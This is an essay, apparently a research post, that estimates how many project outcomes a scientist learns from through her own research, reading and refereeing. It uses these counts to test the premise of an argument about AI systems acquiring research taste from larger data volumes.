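# How many research outcomes a human scientist effectively learns from

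## Why count the research outcomes a scientist learns from?

Research taste is the judgement scientists use to make open-ended decisions, such as which problem to take up, which experiment to run next, whether to spend a week on an odd reading, and when to give up on a project. No rule settles these decisions, and it often takes months or years to find out whether they were good. The usual account is that scientists acquire this judgement by seeing how earlier decisions turned out, both their own and other people's. A research outcome is the result of one such decision, meaning that a project worked, failed or was abandoned. One argument about how good artificial intelligence (AI) could become at research depends on how many research outcomes a scientist learns from in a career.

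Writers define research taste differently. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah uses the term to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland use it for experiment selection, which covers thinking up experiments, ranking them and working out what the results imply. They contrast this with implementation, which is coding and running an experiment. A broader definition includes every ambiguous decision in a project, even which finding should lead the paper. This broader definition best suits a count of outcomes, because a scientist gets evidence on all these decisions, at very different speeds.

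Research taste seems to matter a good deal to how fast research goes. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times faster, with a factor of 3.25 coming from experiment selection. Eight guesses from acquaintances can't establish any particular multiple, but they do suggest that people inside these companies see a wide gap in judgement between colleagues who all passed the same hiring bar.

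### How a researcher comes by taste

On one view, people mostly learn research taste slowly, from examples, although talent plays a part and taste can look like an instinct that some people have and others lack. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, where they write that even experts learn to predict which ideas will work only through substantial experience. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn in a similar way. A network starts with more or less arbitrary settings and improves as training examples correct it. A new researcher's hunches are also more or less arbitrary, and research outcomes are the examples that correct them.

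The examples come slowly. A researcher may learn by the next morning that an experiment was badly designed, but may need most of a year to learn that a problem was a bad choice. Olah observes that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. At three a year, a forty-year career would bring 120. That is a tiny training set by the standards of machine learning, which would explain why judgement about whole projects matures so much later than skill at running experiments.

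However, outcomes contribute more to some parts of taste than to others. Part of taste is gut feeling, which grows through repeated exposure to successes and failures. Another part is explicit understanding, which people can also get from textbooks and teachers. For example, a chemist who knows why a class of reactions runs slowly can reject a proposal on paper without having seen a string of failed attempts. So a scientist who has seen few outcomes may still have learned a lot.

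The other complication is that researchers have ways around the shortage, and Olah's note is mostly a list of them. A researcher can write down a batch of ideas and ask a trusted mentor to score each from one to ten. This takes an afternoon, whereas testing the ideas would take years. She can also watch what happens when other people try ideas she has already had. A researcher who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so other people's papers will occasionally test one of hers. Olah concedes that such feedback is generally worse than feedback from carrying out the idea, but he thinks it can be orders of magnitude more plentiful.

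The claim that researchers get little data is convincing for projects they carry out themselves. But once a mentor's verdicts and other people's results also count as data, whether there is a shortage depends on how much researchers learn from each of these. We can't determine that from a remark about "a few" pieces of feedback a year.

### The data-volume argument

The claim of scarcity does its most important work in an argument about AI, which runs as follows.

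1. People acquire research taste mostly by learning from research outcomes.
2. A human career contains few research outcomes.
3. An AI can learn from many more outcomes than a human career contains.
4. An AI learns enough from each outcome for the larger number to make up for any weakness as a learner.
5. Therefore, an AI can gain research taste as good as a scientist's, or better.

Wen and colleagues hypothesise that humans develop research intuition through experience, while language models can acquire it more efficiently from countless papers and may find patterns that people miss. To test this, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model further on 6,000 pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, each labelled with the method that had done better. They then asked the resulting system, which could also search the literature, to pick the winner in newer pairs. On 45 pairs from research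 on language processing, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time, against 48.9 per cent for panels of five human experts. The gap is only seven correct answers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experts did no better than chance, which could mean that they had seen too few outcomes in their careers to learn from, or that they had learned to make other kinds of decisions.

Another version of the argument concerns future AI systems that do research themselves. Suppose a field needs a thousand experiments to move one step. A human expert might see ten of them up close, whereas many copies of one AI system could pool their findings and learn from all thousand. Human colleagues also pool their findings, but they lose a good deal of detail when they describe them to each other, and counting the outcomes a scientist learns from involves working out how much.

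Premises 3 and 4 are both open to doubt. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that data on coding is abundant but data that demonstrates good research taste is much scarcer. It also expects that when AI systems first match human researchers overall, they will have far more experience but still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that one could train an AI on tasks such as predicting the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, but that the true answers needed to mark its predictions seem very hard to obtain. A large archive of papers is of limited use for learning taste if nobody can say which of the decisions behind them were good.

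Premise 2, that a human career contains few research outcomes, tends to get less scrutiny, perhaps because it sounds obvious. Yet the strength of the whole argument depends on it, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *N* be the number of outcomes that a scientist effectively learns from, and suppose that an AI needs *k* outcomes to learn what the scientist learns from one. To match the scientist, the AI then needs

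*k* × *N* outcomes.

If *k* is 50, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a career contains 120 outcomes, the AI needs 6,000, the size of the training set that Wen and colleagues built. If reading, refereeing and conversation raise the scientist's total to the equivalent of 3,000, the AI needs 150,000. These totals are simplified, since a scientist learns less from the hundredth failure of one kind than from the first. Still, an error in *N* changes the amount of data the AI would require by the same factor, and given what is currently known, *N* could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

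An AI could become better than people at choosing experiments by learning from more observations, by learning more from each one, or by compensating for weak taste with very long deliberation over each choice. Extra deliberation probably helps less and less until a new result comes in. An AI could also combine these routes. The human count matters mainly for the first route, because it is the baseline for judging whether an AI has had more observations than a person. The count doesn't bear on deliberation, but it has some bearing on the second route, because we can't say that a machine learns taste from fewer examples than a person without knowing how many examples the person had.

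### One project, three counts

To count research outcomes, we first have to decide what counts as one. Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning wants to know whether training a language model on corrected versions of its own mistakes makes it better at arithmetic. She works on the question for eight months, runs sixty experiments, finds that the method helps somewhat, and publishes a paper.

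If we count by choice of problem, the eight months give her one outcome, and it is incomplete. By the end she knows that the method works, but whether the question was worth eight months depends on what other people do with the answer, which may not be clear for years.

If each experiment counts as one outcome, the same project has sixty, most of which came back within about a day. Each followed a decision about what to try and could have corrected a hunch. But the outcomes are far from independent. A flaw in her test questions would affect all sixty, and twenty small adjustments to one setting teach her something closer to one lesson than twenty. Running the experiments will also make her better at designing the next one, but perhaps no better at choosing the next problem.

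Counting from the published paper gives a different number again. A casual reader learns one outcome, that the method works, but someone building a training set can extract more. Wen and colleagues pair up methods compared within the same paper and count the one that did better on more benchmarks (standard tests) as the winner. They discard ties and any pair tested on fewer than three benchmarks. If the student compared her method with four older ones on three benchmarks, the five methods could form as many as ten pairs. The unsuccessful experiments, which may well have been most of the sixty, probably don't appear in the paper at all.

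One project can therefore count as one outcome, ten or sixty, depending on the unit. The choice of unit matters most when somebody compares an AI's experience with a person's and uses a different unit for each. If an AI learns from 6,000 pairs of methods and a scientist completes 120 projects in a career, the AI seems to have fifty times the experience. But if each project contains sixty experiments and each experiment counts as an outcome, the scientist has learned from 7,200 outcomes, more than the AI. Neither comparison is fair, because a pair of methods is smaller than a project and has a clearer result than most experiments.

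There is some evidence that good judgement at one of these levels does not guarantee good judgement at another. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents' proposals with the research that human communities later publish, found that the agents shared much of a community's literature and general directions but seldom arrived at its concrete approaches. Agreement with later publications is an imperfect measure of taste, because a community can overlook a good idea, but in this benchmark the proposals that departed from the human research tended to be weaker. If knowing what to work on and knowing how to pursue it are separate abilities, then learning from a thousand outcomes that bear on one may do little to improve the other.

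The project is the most useful unit for counting outcomes over a whole career. Claims that outcomes are scarce are about projects, since nobody thinks scientists see few experiments. A project is also large enough that its success or failure is evidence about whether the problem was well chosen. Experiments within a project still matter because scientists learn quicker, narrower lessons from them.

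When the unit is the project, a direct outcome is the outcome of a project the scientist worked on. A vicarious outcome is the outcome of other people's work that the scientist learned about by reading, refereeing, advising or talking. The student's eight months gave her one direct outcome and gave a vicarious outcome to her adviser, the paper's referees and everybody who heard about it over lunch. Effective outcomes are the total of both kinds after two corrections. Each vicarious outcome is multiplied by its learning weight, which is how much it teaches as a fraction of what a project of one's own teaches, and outcomes that repeat each other count for less than the same number of distinct outcomes.

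We can compare an AI's experience with the effective outcomes of one scientist (the career baseline) or with what all the scientists in a field have learned from together (the field baseline).

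## How many projects does one scientist see through to a result?

Nobody keeps a register of research projects, so a count of one scientist's direct outcomes has to begin with papers, which databases list by author and date. But one project can lead to three papers or to none, and an author may have done very little of the work on a paper. We therefore need to know how many papers a scientist publishes in a career, how many of them she led, and how many other projects she abandoned.

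### Papers in a career

In *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the publishing careers of 1,523,002 scientists in 83 countries whose last papers appeared between 1955 and 2010. Measured from first paper to last, men's careers averaged 11.0 years and 13.2 papers, and women's averaged 9.3 years and 9.6 papers. Both men and women published about 1.3 papers a year, so the difference in totals came largely from career length. The overall average was about 12 papers.

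Twelve will seem low to anyone who has seen a professor's list of publications. The reason is that most people who start publishing stop fairly soon. In an average year, 9.0 per cent of the active men and 10.8 per cent of the active women published their last paper. If the same fraction *d* of scientists leaves every year, the average career lasts about 1/*d* years:

1/0.09 ≈ 11.1 years for men, and 1/0.108 ≈ 9.3 years for women.

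These lengths almost exactly match those that Huang and colleagues measured. At the same rates, only about 9 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women would still be publishing after 25 years. Most of the people in the average left early, so it understates the experience of those who stayed.

Some features of the data make the average too high and others make it too low. In a preprint of the study, Huang and colleagues (2019) report leaving out anyone with a single paper or a career of less than a year, which raises the average. They also note that people who stop publishing often continue doing research in industry or government, where they have less reason to write papers. A database of papers misses the outcomes these people keep learning from. The main database also covers journals much better than conferences, so it misses more of the work in machine learning, because computer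 scientists publish mostly at conferences.

Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* provides the best evidence on long careers. It followed 320,564 scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries, all of whom had been publishing for at least 25 years, had written at least ten articles and were still active in 2023. The study gives two totals for their articles, 16.3 million and 30.7 million, without reconciling them. These work out to an average of 51 or 96 articles per scientist. The smaller total may count an article only once when several of these scientists wrote it together, which would make 96 the better figure for one person's output, but this is a guess. About half the scientists had been publishing for 31 years or less, so many will write more articles.

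Other sources suggest that this range is about right. Grimwade's *Publishing Habits* reports a survey of 323 readers of the magazine *The Scientist*, who had published a median of 27 papers in a median career of 12.5 years, or about 2.2 a year. *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) puts the typical rate in 2015 at about 2.5 papers a year, counting every paper a scientist wrote or co-wrote. Over 35 years, these rates would give 77 and 88 papers. Readers who answer a survey about publishing probably publish more than most, and scientists who stay in the field for 25 years are also a select group. Kwiek and Szymula note that about a third of scientists stop publishing within five years and about half within ten.

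Individual scientists also differ enormously from the average. According to Wang and Barabási, fewer than 1 per cent of some 15 million scientists published at least one paper every year from 1996 to 2011, but they produced 41.7 per cent of all papers. Across fields in American doctoral departments, average output over five years ranged from 1.2 publications per person in history to 10.5 in chemistry. A short publication list does not imply poor judgement. Peter Higgs, for example, had published only 25 papers when he won the Nobel Prize at 84.

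William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed an explanation for this spread. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper, and revise it if the journal asks. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second, and so on, then the number of papers *N* is proportional to the product of all eight:

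*N* ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

A scientist who is twice as good as a colleague at three of these steps, and equal at the rest, will publish eight times as much. Multiplying many independent chances gives a lognormal distribution, in which most people have low totals and a few have very high ones. Those few pull the mean above the median, so more than half of the scientists in such a distribution publish less than the mean.

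The differences also persist. Kwiek and Szymula ranked scientists within their fields by output, giving more weight to papers in prestigious journals. Of those in the top tenth in mid-career, 52 per cent had been in the top tenth early in their careers. So a productive scientist tends to see more outcomes than her colleagues in each decade, which keeps widening the gap in experience.

For the most prolific researchers, the number of papers is not a useful guide to the number of projects. *Too much of a good thing?* covered 163,993 researchers in four areas of medicine and found that 99 per cent had fewer than 20 publications in five years, while the most prolific had a median of 93, or one every 20 days. One of these prolific authors had published 32 letters and 22 review articles but only one original report of a clinical trial. *Analysis of the citation impact of Brazilian researchers in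 oral pathology* reports that a group of 50 researchers averaged 161 papers each over two decades, or about eight a year. Nobody sees that many projects through from conception to result every year, so most of those papers must rest largely on other people's work.

### Papers led and papers shared

One way to correct for shared work is fractional counting, which divides each paper equally among its authors, so each author of a five-author paper gets a fifth of a paper. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, studied more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. In recent decades, researchers had their names on more papers in the first fifteen years of their careers, but their individual publication rate did not rise after adjustment for co-authors.

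*Health sciences faculty publication patterns and related information-seeking behavior* followed staff who had stayed at one American university for at least 15 years. Eleven of them, in applied health sciences, averaged 14.6 papers each in 2005–2009 and 19.7 in 2015–2019, a rise of 35 per cent. Over the same period, the average number of co-authors on each paper rose from 4.5 to 6.5. Dividing papers by the total number of authors on each gives about 2.7 papers per person in the first period and 2.6 in the last, so their share of the work may not have grown even though they published more papers.

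However, fractional counting is designed to share out credit, and it understates how much each person learns. If five people spend a year on a project that fails, each of them sees the whole failure. Counting every paper in full overstates learning, because it treats someone who ran one measurement as if she had worked on the whole project. Wang and Barabási mention laboratory technicians with their names on more than a hundred papers, few of whom get credit as owners of the research. Authorship customs also affect paper counts, and they vary by field. In *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, the share of new PhDs who publish was highest in astrophysics and lowest in economics, probably because the natural sciences work in larger teams that make graduate students co-authors.

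The scientist's part in each paper is a more useful guide for counting direct outcomes, and the order of names roughly indicates it. In many laboratory sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last author heads the group. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* traced these positions for a sample of physicists. In their first few years, they were first or only author on about two-thirds of their papers. By the fifteenth year, that share had fallen to about 20 per cent, and after about thirty years they were last author on 50 to 60 per cent.

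Last-author papers are hard to classify. If the head of a group chose the problem and steered the work, we can fairly count her as having worked on the project, and its outcome as direct. If she advised a student who was pursuing the student's own question, the outcome is vicarious. Author lists don't show which of these happened, so we have to allow for both. If we count a project as direct, we must not count it again among the outcomes she learned from her students.

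Suppose a scientist's share of first-author and sole-author papers falls steadily from two-thirds to a fifth over fifteen years and then stays there. If she publishes at a constant rate for 31 years, she is first or sole author on about 30 per cent of her papers. If we also count most of her last-author papers as hers, the figure is nearer two-thirds. For someone who stops after eleven years, the range is narrower, from about half to two-thirds, because she leaves before she has many last-author papers. These shares come from one sample in one discipline and might be quite different elsewhere. In biology, for instance, early-career researchers seem to lead fewer papers than they used to. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, a study of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, found that the laboratory's young researchers averaged 3.6 articles each in both earlier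 and later cohorts, but those in later cohorts had fewer first-author articles.

### Projects the scientist gave up

A scientist also learns from projects that she started and dropped. There is very little evidence on how many, because publication databases don't show them and a survey would depend on people remembering false starts from years ago. The number also depends on how much work makes an attempt a project. We count here only attempts that took at least a few weeks.

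Shockley's hurdles can be used to estimate roughly how many projects a scientist gives up for each one she publishes. A scientist who has taken up a problem has cleared the first hurdle and has seven left. If she has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each one, her chance of publishing is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, and she gives up roughly one project for each one she publishes. If the chance at each hurdle is 95 per cent, she gives up about 0.4 projects for each one published, and if it is 85 per cent, about 2.1. These percentages are invented, and Shockley wanted to explain differences in output, not to measure failure. But the calculation shows that even a scientist who seldom fails at any one step could abandon as many projects as she publishes.

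Scientists tend to drop failing projects early, so even frequent failures can take up little of their time. If a published project takes twelve months and an abandoned one takes two, a scientist who abandons one project for each one she publishes spends only a seventh of her research time on failures. A range of 0.5 to 2 abandoned projects for each published one therefore seems reasonable.

Scientists learn more from some abandoned projects than from others. A chemist who spends four months on a reaction and shows that it cannot work has a clear result, even if she never writes it up. If she stops because her funding ran out or her collaborator moved away, she learns little about whether the idea was good. Still, she knows why she stopped, and she usually doesn't know that about other people's unpublished failures.

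Paper counts also need correcting because some papers are reviews, and others are slices of a single study that researchers split up to get more publications. The table combines the estimates, assuming that three-quarters of papers represent distinct projects, which is another guess. The average career in the table is the 12-paper one from Huang and colleagues, and the long career uses both averages from Kwiek and Szymula. The last row adds published projects on which the scientist was neither first nor last author, assuming that they account for a third of her papers.

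| | Average finished career | Long career |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 12 | 51–96 |
| Papers the scientist led | 6–8 | 15–64 |
| Published projects she led | 5–6 | 11–48 |
| All projects she led, including abandoned ones | 7–18 | 17–144 |
| All direct outcomes, including projects she only contributed to | 10–21 | 30–168 |

Olah's remark implies 120 outcomes, which is in the upper half of the range for a long career but far too many for the average person who has published research. That range is wide mainly because of last-author papers and abandoned projects. More precise counts of papers would not narrow it much, but a good study of what a few hundred scientists started and what happened to each attempt would help much more.

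A long career is probably the better comparison for the data-volume argument, since people who claim that AI could match a scientist's taste usually have an experienced scientist in mind. Even over three decades of research, a scientist may well see fewer than a hundred of her own projects reach a result.

### Experiments inside a project

No database records experiments either, so we have to estimate their number from how long the work takes.

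The doctoral student in machine learning who ran sixty experiments in eight months is a plausible case. Someone whose small models train in an hour might run two hundred in that time, while someone whose models take weeks to train might manage ten. The computer's log would list many more, because it records each training run separately. If the student tries five values of one setting with four values of another, and repeats each combination from three random starting points, she will have logged sixty runs by morning. They count here as one experiment because they all test one decision about what to try.

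A biologist who works with cells gets results more slowly. Suppose an experiment takes two weeks, she runs two at a time, and the project lasts three years of 48 working weeks each. She then completes 144 experiments. If she does each one three times to check that the result holds, which is common practice, she has 48 distinct experiments, or 16 a year, compared with 90 a year for the machine-learning student. A biologist who has to breed a new strain of mice before she can test anything may complete fewer than ten distinct experiments in the whole project.

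Over nine years of training, roughly a doctorate followed by a postdoctoral position, the cell biologist would complete three projects and about 150 distinct experiments. In the same time, at eight months a project, the machine-learning researcher would complete thirteen projects and about 800 experiments. A single figure for "a scientist" would therefore be misleading, and anyone comparing an AI with human researchers should say which field the humans work in.

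The biologist learns about experiment design from most of these experiments. She learns whether her controls worked, whether her measurements could detect an effect of the expected size, and whether she changed too many things at once. But she could design all 48 experiments well and still discover, after three years, that the protein she studied has no important role in the disease.

A few experiments in each project do bear on the choice of problem. Before the biologist commits three years to the protein, she can delete its gene and see whether the cells behave differently. If they don't, she has good evidence within a month that she should work on something else. The machine-learning student can try her method on a very small model before she builds a larger one. A project might contain two or three tests like these, usually near the start, and researchers who run them get more feedback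 on their choice of problems than their number of finished projects suggests.

Scientists also tend to run experiments and choose problems at different stages of their careers. A doctoral student runs experiments nearly every week, but her adviser often chose the problem, so its success or failure mainly tests the adviser's judgement. Twenty years later she may choose problems for a whole group and rarely run an experiment herself. The physicists' shift from first author to last author fits this pattern, although author order is only indirect evidence of who decided what. By mid-career, a scientist may have learned from several hundred experiments she designed but only a handful of problems she chose.

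## How many results does a scientist meet by reading and refereeing?

In surveys since 2012, researchers have said that they read about 20 journal articles a month, or 240 a year. Even in a long career, a scientist probably sees no more than about 170 of her own projects finish. If every article she read counted as one vicarious outcome, she would get more outcomes from a year of reading than from three decades of research. The true number is smaller, because she reads some articles twice, some report nothing new, and she may misremember how much she reads.

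### The reading surveys

Most of the evidence on how much scientists read comes from one series of American surveys, which Donald King began in 1977 under a contract with the National Science Foundation. The information scientist Carol Tenopir later joined him. In their main question, described in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015), they asked people approximately how many scholarly articles they had read in the past 30 days. They counted an article as read only if the person had gone beyond the title and abstract into the body of the text. They multiplied the answer by twelve to estimate a year's reading.

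Few people can say how they read each of twenty articles, so the researchers asked for details of only the latest one, such as how long it took and how carefully the person read it. This is a version of the critical incident technique from psychology. It makes the answers more accurate, but it gives someone who reads two articles a month the same weight as someone who reads sixty. The details therefore describe the average respondent's habits better than the average reading.

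The table shows how the answers have changed. The 1977 figures come from Scientific American's *Scientists Reading Fewer Papers for First Time in 35 Years*. The Finnish figure comes from a separate survey of 528 academics, which Wildemuth (2020) reviewed in *The Types of Publications Read by Finnish Scholars Vary with Their Purposes*. The 2018 figures come from *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019).

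| Year | Respondents | Articles a month (mean) | Minutes per article (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | US scientists | 12–13 | 48 |
| 1993 | US university scientists and social scientists | 16 | – |
| 2005 | US university scientists and social scientists | 23 | 31 |
| 2012 | Staff at five US universities, all subjects | 21 | 32 |
| 2016 | Academics in Finland | 20 | – |
| 2018 | Researchers in many countries | 20 | 59 |

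Between 1977 and 2005, scientists nearly doubled the number of articles they read but spent much less time on each. In a 2008 article, Tenopir and King multiplied the average number of articles read by the average time spent on each and found that total reading time had risen only from about 120 to 144 hours a year. Almost half of the growth in articles read came from those found by searching, which rose from 17 to 78 a year, while the number found by browsing barely changed. This matters for learning because people who search usually have a question already, so they are less likely than those who browse to come across projects they would never have thought of.

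The surveys have serious weaknesses. In 2012, roughly 11,000 people may have received the invitation and 877 replied, just under 8 per cent. The response rate for the 2018 survey is unknown because an engineers' society, a publisher and a funding database passed on the invitation. About a third of the 606 usable replies came from engineers, another third from social scientists, and only 5 per cent from the life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics combined. People who answer questions about reading may also read more than their colleagues.

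The mean time respondents said they spent on their latest article rose from 32 minutes in 2012 to 59 in 2018, probably more because of who answered than because people went back to reading slowly. The 2018 survey included many students, and respondents under 30 reported 85 minutes, compared with 42 for those 60 and over. The medians differ much less, at 25 minutes in 2012 and 30 in 2018.

### The dispute over a decline

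In February 2014, *Nature* reported that scientists were reading fewer papers for the first time in 35 years. Scientific American's reprint keeps the original text, in which the number of articles scientists and social scientists read each month fell from 27 in 2005 to 22 in 2012. Tenopir suggested that people had probably run out of time to read more.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, challenged the story on the academic-publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. He noted that only one of the five universities in the 2012 survey had taken part in 2005, and that the response rate had fallen from 28 to 8 per cent. The answers also varied widely, from 0 to 255 articles a month in 2005. A few very high answers can change the mean a lot, so a small difference between two means is weak evidence that most people's habits have changed.

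At Davis's prompting, Tenopir reanalysed the data with medians and confidence intervals and found no statistical difference between the two years. *Nature* corrected the story to say that scientists may be reaching a peak in their reading, and the journalist wrote that he should have checked the statistics before publishing. The original figures are also puzzling, because Tenopir and colleagues give the 2005 average as 281 articles a year, which is about 23 a month, not 27. On that figure, the drop to 264 a year in 2012 was only 6 per cent.

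Davis thought the corrected account was still too confident, because two similar results in a row can't show that growth has stopped. He thought the long upward trend might well continue. Since then, the Finnish and international surveys have both found about 20 articles a month, which fits a plateau better than continued growth. But these surveys reached different kinds of people, so the case for a plateau remains fairly weak. The dispute makes little difference to a count of outcomes, since 20 and 23 articles a month lead to similar totals and individual scientists differ by much more than that.

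### How much reading varies from person to person

In the 2018 survey, the mean was 19.9 articles a month and the median was 10. The mean excludes six people who claimed to read more than 200 articles a month. Including them raises it to 26.4, which implies that they averaged about 670 articles a month each, or more than 20 a day. The median is 10 either way, so it better represents an ordinary researcher.

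We can use the gap between mean and median to estimate how widely reading varies. Suppose that the amount people read follows a lognormal distribution, the same lopsided pattern that Shockley's hurdles predict for the number of papers people write. Then

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2),

where σ measures the spread. A ratio of 19.9 to 10 gives a σ of about 1.17. At that value, a tenth of researchers would read more than 45 articles a month and another tenth would read about two or fewer. The curve somewhat exaggerates the spread that the survey found, but it does suggest that a keen reader could meet as many results in a year as a reluctant one meets in twenty.

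Differences between disciplines look smaller and less reliable. In 2018, social scientists reported reading 26 articles a month, researchers in the natural sciences and mathematics 24, computer scientists 17, engineers 16 and medical researchers 15. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and the natural-science group contained only about 30 people. In the 2012 survey, however, medical researchers were among those who read the most. Wildemuth reports that researchers in Finland did not differ significantly by discipline in the number of journal articles they read. There is therefore little basis for saying that natural scientists learn from more of other people's results than social scientists do.

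The figure for computer scientists may be too low, because they rated conference papers more important than other groups did, and some may not have counted these as articles. The Finnish researchers asked about conference papers and research reports separately and found that academics read about five a month on top of their 20 journal articles. About a quarter of the Finnish respondents read none, so heavier readers raise this average too.

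### From readings to new results

A count of readings is not a count of papers. Tenopir and King warn that if someone reads the same article four times, the surveys count four readings. In the 2018 survey, 67 per cent of people said that they were reading their latest article for the first time, and in Finland the share was over 70 per cent. An article can have only one first reading, so multiplying by this share removes the repeats:

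239 readings a year × 0.67 ≈ 160 new articles for the mean, and 120 × 0.67 ≈ 80 for the median.

People don't read all of these closely. When Tenopir and colleagues asked in 2018 how thoroughly people had read their latest article, 36 per cent said they had read all of it with great care and 34 per cent said they had read parts of it with great care. Another 23 per cent had paid attention to the main points, and 8 per cent had skimmed it or looked only at particular sections, such as the figures or conclusions. If first readings are as thorough as the rest, the median researcher reads about 29 new articles a year in full with great care, and the mean is about 57.

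These answers probably make reading sound more careful than it is. Researchers who spent an afternoon on an article, or feel they should have, have some reason to say they read it closely. Everyone who answered this question had also stayed with the survey after many others dropped out. David Nicholas, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American, concluded from the computer logs of scholars working online that they "power-browse", moving among articles with four or five browser windows open. He says they were probably hunting for snippets long before journals went online.

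People also change what they mean by reading. In a comment on Davis's article, a representative of HighWire, a company that puts journals online, described interviews in which researchers claimed to read two or three journals regularly in 2002 and eight to ten in 2012. The interviewers found that by 2012 "reading a journal" had come to mean reading its emailed table of contents. The surveys' definition of reading excludes titles and abstracts, but a respondent can easily forget it while estimating a month's reading.

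In the 2012 survey, 74 per cent of respondents said they already knew the information in the latest article they had read. They had most often learned it from another article, but 13 per cent of those who said where had heard it in informal discussion and 7 per cent had received it in a colleague's email. The question is rather vague, since someone could answer yes because she knew the general finding or because she had already read the same article. Taken literally, the answer implies that only a quarter of readings bring new information, or about 60 a year at the 2012 mean. A more cautious conclusion is that what people read overlaps heavily with what they hear from colleagues, so we can't simply add the two.

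One article can report many results. A review article might summarise the results of a hundred projects in a sentence each, and most research papers begin by describing earlier attempts at the same problem. If we counted every result a scientist came across in print, the total could reach thousands a year. Most of these would be bare statements that something worked, with little about the decisions behind the project. It seems more sensible to count each new article as one vicarious outcome and leave out the brief mentions.

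Scientists also read for reasons other than learning how projects turned out. In 2012, 59 per cent of the latest readings were for research and writing, 20 per cent for teaching and 13 per cent for keeping up with the field. When people could pick any number of effects from a list, 62 per cent said the article had added to their general knowledge and 24 per cent said it had narrowed, broadened or changed the focus of their work. Only 6 per cent said it had made them question their work. Readers may not notice every way an article influences them, but these answers suggest that published results seldom make scientists doubt choices they have already made.

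### AI summaries

The latest reading counts date from before researchers could ask an AI system to summarise a paper. Many now use AI to find or summarise research. Elsevier surveyed 3,200 researchers in 2025, according to *Elsevier reports*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor. It found that 58 per cent used AI, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. It also found that 61 per cent used AI mainly to find recent research and 51 per cent found it useful for collecting and summarising literature. These last two figures probably cover only AI users, since 61 per cent is more than the 58 per cent who used AI at all. If so, about 30 per cent of all respondents found AI useful for collecting and summarising literature.

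Younger researchers seem to be changing their habits fastest. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports the results of a Springer Nature survey of 10,480 researchers in March 2026. About 48 per cent of those with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with 34 per cent of those with twenty years or more. These figures combine gathering information with editing, and using AI to edit a paper doesn't replace reading other people's.

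Neither publisher's results show whether summaries lead people to read fewer papers in full. A researcher might use summaries to choose articles better and still read as many as before. She might also read only the summary, especially if she is short of time. In *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025), fewer than half of the respondents said they have time to do research.

If summaries replace full reading, a scientist could meet more results than before but learn less from each. A summary may report that a treatment worked but omit that the researchers tried three doses, or that the effect appeared in only one group of patients. *Zero Click Readership* (2026), an opinion article in The Scholarly Kitchen, warns that early-career researchers who rely on AI summaries may not learn to evaluate manuscripts critically. This is plausible, since people presumably learn to spot weak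 evidence by looking at a lot of evidence, but nobody has yet followed a group of young researchers to test this prediction.

Future surveys will need a new question to detect a shift from articles to AI summaries. Under the old definition of reading, a scientist who replaced ten articles a month with a hundred summaries would appear to have stopped reading, although she would be encountering ten times as many results.

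### Refereeing

A referee reads a manuscript submitted to a journal and advises the editor on whether to publish it. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe reported in *A billion-dollar donation* (2021) that the average referee completes 4.73 reviews a year, using data from Publons, a website where researchers record their reviews. They assumed that each review takes six hours, since earlier surveys had found typical times of 5 to 8.5 hours. The average referee therefore spends about 28 hours a year on reviews, and gives each manuscript at least six times as long as survey respondents say they spend on an article.

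Most referees do less than the average. Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018) found that about 10 per cent of the referees in its records had written about 50 per cent of the reviews. If the same split applies to the later average, the busiest tenth complete about 24 reviews a year each and the others about 2.6.

Reviews also outnumber manuscripts, because a referee often sees the same paper again after the authors have revised it. Publons assumes that an accepted manuscript gets two reviews in the first round and one in the second, that a rejected one gets only the first two, and that journals accept 55 per cent of the manuscripts they send to referees. A hundred manuscripts then need

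(55 × 3) + (45 × 2) = 255 reviews.

If one of the original referees does the second-round review, two people see each manuscript. Then 200 of the 255 reviews, or 78 per cent, are a referee's first look at a manuscript. The table applies these proportions to an average referee, the busiest tenth of referees and the rest.

| | Average referee | Busiest tenth | Other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | 4.7 | 24 | 2.6 |
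| Different manuscripts a year | 3.7 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Of these, rejected by the journal | 1.7 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Hours a year | 28 | 142 | 16 |

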